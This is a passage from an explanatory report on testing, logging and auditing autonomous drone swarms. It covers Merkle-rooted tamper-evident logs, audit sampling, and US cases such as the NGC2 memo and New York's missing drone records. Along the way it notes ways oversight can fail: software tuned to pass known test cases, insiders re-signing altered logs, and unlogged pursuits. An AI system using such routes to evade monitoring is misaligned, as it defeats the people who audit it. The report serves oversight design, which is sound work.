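Each test can mislead if it is set up badly. In the mission test, the order has to bypass the ground station, or the result will show only that the ground station rejects it. In the data test, someone has to search the memory of the drones, the ground station and any server the maker runs. The route test needs a tracker with its own receiver, because a drone with a false position could cross the fence while reporting that it was inside. It also needs an empty field with a temporary fence, and a safety pilot who can cut the motors.

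The escalation test depends partly on the recognition program, which must detect when a person starts moving. No such program is perfect, so the service should split the test in two. In simulation, the software receives a correct "person moving" label and passes only if it commits no violations. In the field, actors should walk, crawl and carry a child. The service might accept one missed movement in 20 in the field test, because the two-minute limit on closer looks applies even when the program misses a movement.

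The maker can run the simulations and share the cost among its customers. But the fire service, or a tester it hires, should choose some of the cases and keep them secret until the day of the test, because a maker that knows every case in advance can tune the software to pass them.

### Test again after a change

A test result applies to one combination of software, recognition model, payload and user. If any of them changes, the old result may no longer hold:

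- **Software.** A new version of the task-sharing program might create tasks by a route that skips the rule checker. All four simulated tests should run again after every update, along with the field tests for any limit whose code has changed.
- **Recognition model.** A better model may find more possible survivors and so lengthen the operator's queue. The escalation test therefore has to include the people who will answer.
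- **Payload.** A heavier camera might reduce a drone's braking from 3 m/s² to 2. At 12 m/s it would then need a buffer of 53 metres instead of 41, and would cross a fence it used to respect. A sharper camera can break the data limit from the same height.
- **User.** When the police borrow the swarm, the program stays the same but the keys, orders and forbidden actions all change. The police should repeat all four tests with their own orders and operators.

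The ground station can help enforce this by storing a list of tested combinations and blocking the launch if any drone doesn't match the list. This is a problem when the maker sends an urgent security fix during a fire. If the flaw is hard to exploit, the service could finish the day on the old version. Otherwise, it could install the fix and fly with fewer permissions until the simulated tests finish, for example by letting the drones sweep strips but not take closer looks.

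The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 already requires testing of any changes made to a weapon after its first operational tests, and monitoring to detect when a new design or environment calls for more testing. The directive does not cover the army's unarmed camera swarm.

### When AI writes the change

A newer rule does cover the camera swarm. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a Department of War instruction in force since 8 September, applies to nearly all the department's software, whether or not the system using it is armed. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The instruction requires a human to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. It treats AI-written code as "unverified input" that must go through the same or similar reviews and security tests as human-written code.

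Harper (2026) emphasises in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that developers remain accountable for the result. They must also record the models, model versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software. After finding a mistake, an investigator could use that record to find other programs that may contain it.

The rule is weak for a swarm because it doesn't require the reviewer to come from outside the development team or set a minimum time for a review. A programmer who approves hundreds of machine-written changes a day also faces the temptation to approve them without checking carefully, as does an operator with a long queue of requests.

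Someone also has to decide which functions are critical. The fence monitor and the approval gate plainly are. The task-sharing program may not look critical, but an AI-written change that makes it create more tasks could overload the operator who must approve them. An army should therefore run its refusal tests after any change to the mission software, even if no one has classed the change as critical.

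The instruction excludes software that the department develops with research and prototype funds until the software moves into acquisition or operational use. An experimental swarm could therefore fly for months before the instruction applies. The department can also grant exceptions.

### Fewer independent testers

The Pentagon's independent test office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the armed services' own tests of major weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth argued that the office did redundant work that slowed weapons delivery, and he expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. Less than six months earlier, the office had issued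 a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024).

The office has since regained some staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports 45 authorised civilian posts in January 2026, unevenly spread. The land warfare group went from 19 posts before the order to five afterwards, and the cyber group from ten to nine. The office is therefore better placed to test whether a swarm accepts a forged order than to test whether it behaves properly in a village.

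Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) says that staff also reported gaps in electronic warfare expertise, which they would need to judge how a swarm behaves when jammed. The office closed its directorate for emerging technologies and oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes in the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route to the field. Staff feared that the services would use this route to avoid tests. GAO describes a higher risk of undocumented faults but does not report any weapon that reached troops with a fault the office would have caught.

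By 31 July 2026 the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its public website, according to a letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). Readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them. An official said that adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into a profile of American weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is reasonable, but removing whole reports also hides whether anyone tested a system's limits. A fire service would want to know that before buying software developed for the army.

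Congress, by contrast, used the defence act for 2026 to require the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. The Pentagon is also looking for tools that could do some of the work. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit sought a system that would test AI under failing networks and hostile inputs, and compare people working alone, AI alone and the two together. The September software instruction requires independent testers to accept validated automated results when these are realistic enough, but an independent government team must still run periodic cyber tests.

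Automated tests would let a small office check many more cases, but the tests themselves also need checking. In an earlier set of Guarded Swarms recordings, the researchers first blamed the swarm for an incomplete run and long delays that the test equipment had caused. They found the error by reconstructing the timing of every event. A tester responsible for too many programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, is less likely to do that, and could just as easily miss an error that records a refusal when the swarm took a forbidden action.

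## Record what the swarm did and audit it afterwards

An investigator has to work with whatever the swarm recorded during the flight. Suppose a man complains that a fire service drone followed him across his land for twenty minutes, but the operator remembers approving only two minutes. If the swarm kept no log, the fire service has only the operator's memory to answer the complaint.

### What the log has to hold

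| Record | Question it helps to settle |
|---|---|
| The signed mission order and every amendment | Who sent the swarm, and could it follow anyone? |
| Versions of the mission software, flight software, recognition model and rule file | Had anyone tested this combination? |
| Each request and answer, with times | Did a person approve, and how quickly? |
| What the operator saw, how old it was and how many requests were waiting | Could a careful person have judged it? |
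| Route changes, with the reason for each | Why was the drone over this garden? |
| Camera direction, height, zoom and recording state | What could the drone have filmed? |
| Refusals and overrides | Did anyone try to break a limit or switch one off? |

An entry for the disputed flight might read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 412, at 14:22:31 |
| Drone and order | Drone 7; valley search, second version, signed by M. Reyes |
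| Software | Mission 4.2, flight 2.9, recognition model 11, rules 3 |
| Request | Follow a person walking north |
| Reason | Person moved during a closer look; match score 0.71 |
| Shown to the operator | Ten-second clip, map, unsearched strip; video 1.2 seconds old; three requests waiting |
| Answer | Approved by J. Lind after 21 seconds; 8 seconds of the clip played |
| Limit | One drone, two minutes |
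| Hash of the clip | 9c41… |
| Hash of entry 411 | 5f0a… |

The software should never edit an old entry, so a later one records when the drone turned away and the pursuit ended. If that later entry gives 14:24:50 and the drone's track matches, the operator is right.

Public police logs contain much less. The Hayward Police Department's *Flight Logs* (2026) in California list the date, case number, duration, place and purpose of each flight. On 23 March, a drone flew for 114 minutes at a street junction, and the log gives the purpose as "Public Safety". A resident can't tell from this whether the drone followed anyone or who approved the flight. The department may hold fuller records.

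Recording everything in full detail isn't practical. In 2021 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies to keep far more computer logs. OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) says most agencies found it unworkable to store vast quantities of logs without a clear use, and tells them to set priorities by risk. A swarm could record each drone's position once a second and save full detail only around requests, refusals, closer looks and changes of route.

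### How a log shows that someone has changed it

A tamper-evident log relies on hashes. A hash is a short number that a program calculates from a file, and the calculation is designed so that even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different number. The log works like this:

1. The software writes entry 1 and calculates its hash.
2. It copies that hash into entry 2, then calculates the hash of the whole of entry 2 and copies it into entry 3, and so on. The entries now form a chain.
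3. Suppose someone later changes a time in entry 2. Its hash changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 3.
4. After the flight, the software combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one number is left. This number, the Merkle root, summarises the entire log.
5. The fire service signs the root and the number of entries with its secret key, and sends both to an outsider, such as the city's auditor.
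6. The auditor can later recalculate everything from the log and compare the result with the signed root.

The fifth step matters because an insider could change entry 2 and recalculate every hash after it. The new chain would be consistent, but its root would differ from the one the auditor already holds. In the role-change protocol by Qin and colleagues, the operator signs the root. An owner who controlled the signing key could rewrite the log and sign it again, so the signature protects outsiders only if they receive the root before anyone has a reason to alter the record.

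The auditing program works without a connection to the swarm, using the log, the operator's public key and a signed list of the robots, their keys and their permissions. In tests it verified every genuine record and rejected altered ones. The sensor, not the robot requesting a new role, must sign the observation that justifies the change, so the robot can't fabricate the justification on its own.

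The Merkle root also lets an auditor check one entry without seeing the others. Proving that an entry belongs to a log of 2,000 takes about 11 hashes, because halving 2,000 eleven times leaves roughly one. The fire service could give the man only the entry about him and prove that it belongs to the sealed log.

### What an intact log leaves open

A valid signature shows which sensor produced a reading, but not whether the reading was right. If the recognition program labeled a branch as a person, the log will still contain that error.

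The log cannot show whether the operator considered an approval before giving it. If a clip was on screen for eight seconds, the operator may have been looking at another drone the whole time. Longo warns that organisations tend to assume that logs, reviews and formal sign-offs can secure responsibility, when these measures may only demonstrate control on paper. Viewing times, the length of the queue and whether the operator caught planted errors are better evidence of attention than the approval itself, though they are all indirect.

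The chain also can't reveal events that the software never logged. If a faulty mission program follows someone without requesting approval, its log may have no record of it. The flight software should therefore keep a separate record of position and camera direction, which the auditor should compare with the mission log. The auditor could then see, for example, that a drone circled a moving person for twenty minutes with approval for only two.

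### When a drone doesn't come back

If drone 7 loses contact behind a ridge and burns, the ground station still has the operator's answers but no record of what the drone did after it lost contact.

While a drone can reach its neighbours, it can send them its latest hash every ten seconds. A common kind of hash is 32 bytes long, so twenty drones would send 64 bytes a second between them, plus signatures and addresses, which even a poor radio link can easily carry. If someone recovers a drone's memory chip, they can use the hash to check whether the record on it is genuine. But the hash proves only that a record existed if the chip is destroyed, so each drone should also copy the text of important entries to two neighbours.

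Qin and colleagues go further and have every robot keep a copy of one shared log. As with a change of role, 14 of 20 drones must sign a record before it is added to the sequence. Any two groups of 14 share at least eight members, so two conflicting versions of a record cannot both be accepted if no more than six drones are faulty. The researchers tested this with separate programs on one computer, one of which deliberately signed conflicting records. The honest programs' logs agreed with one another, and those programs detected the faulty one.

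That design is less suitable for a swarm that is losing drones. If 7 of the 20 drones are out of reach, the other 13 cannot add anything to the shared log. A drone that restarts may also lose its record of what it has signed. It would be safer for each drone to keep its own chain and for the ground station to join the chains later, marking which entries arrived late.

Auditors then have to report any gaps in the records. Twenty drones on a 35-minute search fly a total of 700 drone-minutes. If two drones each have a ten-minute gap in their records, nobody can verify 20 of those minutes, or about 3%. If the owner counts the gaps as compliant flying, crews have an incentive to lose records.

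An army also risks an enemy capturing a drone and reading its log. The drone can encrypt each entry so that only headquarters can decrypt it, which lets the drone add records but not read old ones. Before attacking, an armed drone should also wait for headquarters or another drone to confirm that it has stored the approval and the picture on which the approval was based.

### How many records to read

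If twenty drones each send an approval request every ten minutes, a 40-minute flight produces 80 requests and 25 flights produce 2,000. Reading them all at three minutes each would take 100 hours, so the fire service will want to check a sample.

Suppose 1% of the requests, 20 in all, ended in a breach of policy, and an auditor picks 100 entries at random, which is 5% of the total. Each breach has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample, so the auditor has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of finding none of the 20.

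| Entries read | Chance of missing all 20 bad entries | Chance of missing both, if there are only two |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 90% |
| 200 | 12% | 81% |
| 300 | 4% | 72% |
| 500 | 0.3% | 56% |

If 300 entries are clean, the auditor can conclude that the breach rate is probably below 1%, though the 2,000 entries could still contain as many as 18 breaches. (The more cautious formula used earlier for test runs would give 1.3%.) This conclusion assumes that readers recognise every breach they read. If they recognise only half, the chance of a falsely clean result from 300 entries rises from 4% to 21%.

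The last column of the table shows why auditors should read every high-risk entry. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 requests were to follow a person, and the operator wrongly approved two of them. A random sample of 300 would miss both 72% of the time. A careful reader would find both by reading all 40, which takes two hours. The fire service should also review every override and every gap in the log, and an army should review every position it sent to artillery and every strike. Both should still check a random sample of the remaining entries, because someone may have put a dangerous request in the wrong category.

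The auditor, not the unit, should draw the sample of log entries from all 25 flights, and only after the log is sealed. If all 20 breaches happened on one flight, an auditor who read every entry from two randomly chosen flights would have a 92% chance of missing them.

A program can compare every flight track with every approval and list the pursuits that ran longer than approved, so checks like this don't need sampling. That leaves people more time to check what a program can't, such as whether the picture justified the approval.

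Auditors also have to review the clips before the service deletes them. The log holds a hash of each clip, so the service can delete the clip without breaking the chain, but then nobody can see what the operator saw. If the 25 flights take five months and the service deletes video after 30 days, most of the video will be gone before the audit starts. Drawing 12 entries after each flight and keeping their clips until someone has reviewed them avoids this.

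### An Army network that did not log its users

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a US Army network that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, so a reconnaissance swarm might well send its sightings through it. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, rated it "very high risk" in an internal memo. "We cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote, according to the Reuters report *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need, and the system kept no log of their actions.

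The Army also could not verify that the software was secure. One outside company's application had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others had more than 200 each that still needed assessment. In *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau also quotes Chiulli describing "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

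Anduril, which leads the team that built the prototype, called the memo an outdated snapshot and said it had already dealt with the problems. Palantir, a partner, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. The Army's chief information officer said the memo had helped the service sort and reduce the risks. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said the company had turned on features that its software already had but the initial prototype lacked (Washington Technology, *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time*, 2025). If so, a buyer could avoid the same gap cheaply by requiring user logs in the first version.

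The gap mattered because soldiers were already using the prototype. They fired 26 live howitzer missions with it during an exercise that September. Public accounts don't include the date of the fix, so outsiders cannot tell whether those missions left a record of who did what.

Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the Army was scanning new software continuously and putting every application through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews. These steps address the complaint about insecure software, but an investigator couldn't use them alone to find out which user opened a target's position. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Army was satisfied enough with the prototype to choose Anduril in June to lead the network's shared data layer.

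Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, objected to how Chiulli had raised the problem, saying that "writing a memo is not how we're going to do business" and that a conversation would have been enough. A conversation may well fix a fault sooner, but it leaves no record for an auditor. The public learned about the missing logs only because someone leaked the memo, and leaks may become rarer. Defense One's *The D Brief* (2025) quotes a Washington Post report that the Pentagon planned non-disclosure agreements and random polygraph tests for headquarters staff, probably more than 5,000 people.

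### New York's missing flight records

New York City law requires an inspector general to check every year whether the police follow their published policies on surveillance technology. In 2024 the inspector reviewed the police's use of drones but could not complete the check. The New York City Department of Investigation, in *DOI’s Office of the Inspector General* (2024), reported that the police had supplied deployment records from only one unit, the Transit Bureau, and only two of their three flight waivers. The police had recorded 2,871 drone deployments so far that year, compared with 540 in all of 2023.

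The inspector could still compare the written policy with what officers described. The policy said one technical unit operated and supervised every flight, but at least five other parts of the force had run their own drones. It also did not mention that some drones could fly autonomously or break windows.

The inspector made ten recommendations, and the NYPD (2025) accepted them all. By April 2026 it had fully carried out seven and partly carried out the other three, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI’s Office of the Inspector General* (2026). But all ten were to update the written policy, and none was to provide the missing flight records. Even if the department carries out all ten, its inspector could still be unable to check any flight outside the Transit Bureau.

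Two recommendations from other reviews would have helped more, but the police rejected them. One was to track whether officers use surveillance technology as the policies describe. The other was to make the unit that films public gatherings give specific reasons in its request logs instead of stock phrases, which explain nothing but would still pass every hash check.

Published flight logs let people outside a police department examine its drone use. *A look at SFPD's new drone program* (Melendez and Myers, 2026) used San Francisco's logs to track more than 600 police flights a month. The City of Berkeley plans to publish flight logs and incident types, usually within an hour of a drone's return. Outsiders also need to know what published figures leave out. For example, the statistics on the *San Rafael PD Flight Dashboard* omit flights before 20 February 2026, when the police department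 linked its drone software to its dispatch system.

### Reviews of autonomous weapons

Even less is public about the senior reviews that Directive 3000.09 requires. The Pentagon publishes the criteria for these reviews, but there appears to be no public list of the weapons that officials have approved, rejected or exempted by waiver. The defence act for 2025 requires periodic reports to Congress through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, so some lawmakers should know more than the public.

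These reviews take place before a weapon reaches troops, so logs from the field are needed to check whether commanders later kept to the approved targets, areas and times. The army's unarmed camera swarm doesn't need a senior review, which makes its logs more important.

### Who should do the audit

| Auditor | What it can see | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit | Everything, immediately | Retrain or discipline staff, ground the swarm | It judges its own work |
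| An inspector general | What the law allows and the agency hands over | Publish findings, recommend changes, refer crimes to prosecutors | The agency may withhold records or reject the advice |
| The supplier | Technical records the customer shares | Correct the software, or stop updates if the contract allows | It may be at fault, and wants to keep the customer |
| A court | Evidence it orders the parties to produce | Award damages, exclude evidence, stop a practice | Someone must first bring a case |
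| A legislature | Reports, testimony and its own auditors' findings | Change the law or withhold money | It rarely looks at individual flights |

The unit is best placed to find a problem quickly, but it may stop checking. City auditors found that New York police had neglected their required monthly self-inspections of body cameras and could not produce more than half of the inspection sheets the auditors requested (BK Reader, *Audit finds NYPD failing to comply with body camera transparency laws*). Oakland police reported 170 drone deployments in 2025 and no complaints to internal affairs about their military equipment, which includes drones (KALW, 2026). The lack of complaints is weak evidence that nothing went wrong, because people seldom complain about a drone they didn't notice.

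Overseers also sometimes accept an assurance instead of an audit. The LA Local's *LAPD approves $2.1 million expansion of Drone First Responder program* (2026) reports that a Los Angeles police commissioner asked whether the force fully controlled its drone data. An officer said it did, and the commission then unanimously approved a $2.1 million donation to expand the programme. The officer may have been right, but the commissioners could have asked for the access log to check.

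Legislatures have the most leverage, though they tend to use it on budgets. Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding* reports that the final defence bill for 2026 held back half of the Army's money for the network until the Army explained its plans for buying, testing and fielding it. GAO, Congress's auditor, had been examining the programme since January 2025, and its report, *Army Modernization* (2026), recommended a detailed schedule and a full cost estimate. Congress would not learn from either one whether the Army can now see what the network's users do.

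The fire service needs more than one auditor. Its own supervisor can read every high-risk entry within days of a flight. The city's auditor can hold the signed roots, draw the random sample and report the results to the council, which controls the money. The maker should receive fault records without the video so it can correct the software. To avoid New York's problem, the city should give its auditor direct access to the logs, so the audit doesn't depend on the fire service choosing to send them.

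### The case for secrecy

Armies and police forces have good reasons to keep logs secret. A full log shows where the drones flew, what they failed to detect, how long operators took to answer and what made the software reject a request. An enemy could use it to plan a route past the swarm. A police log can reveal a victim's address or an unfinished investigation. Even a public list of signed roots would show how often a unit flies.

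These are reasons to restrict who reads the log, but it should still be audited. An inspector with a security clearance can read all of it and publish part of the findings. The DoD Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, did this after senior officials discussed air strikes in a group chat that included a journalist. The inspector compared the messages with a secret email about the operation and published a redacted report. An army unit could give its signed roots to a cleared inspector, who would not have to publish them.

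The public then has to trust an inspector whose access depends partly on the organisation under inspection. Publishing a few numbers would help: the number of high-risk entries, how many the inspector read, how many broke the rules, and what share of flying time went unrecorded. An army could release them once a year for a whole force, so they reveal little about any one unit. If the inspector received records from only one unit, as in New York, the release should include that fact.
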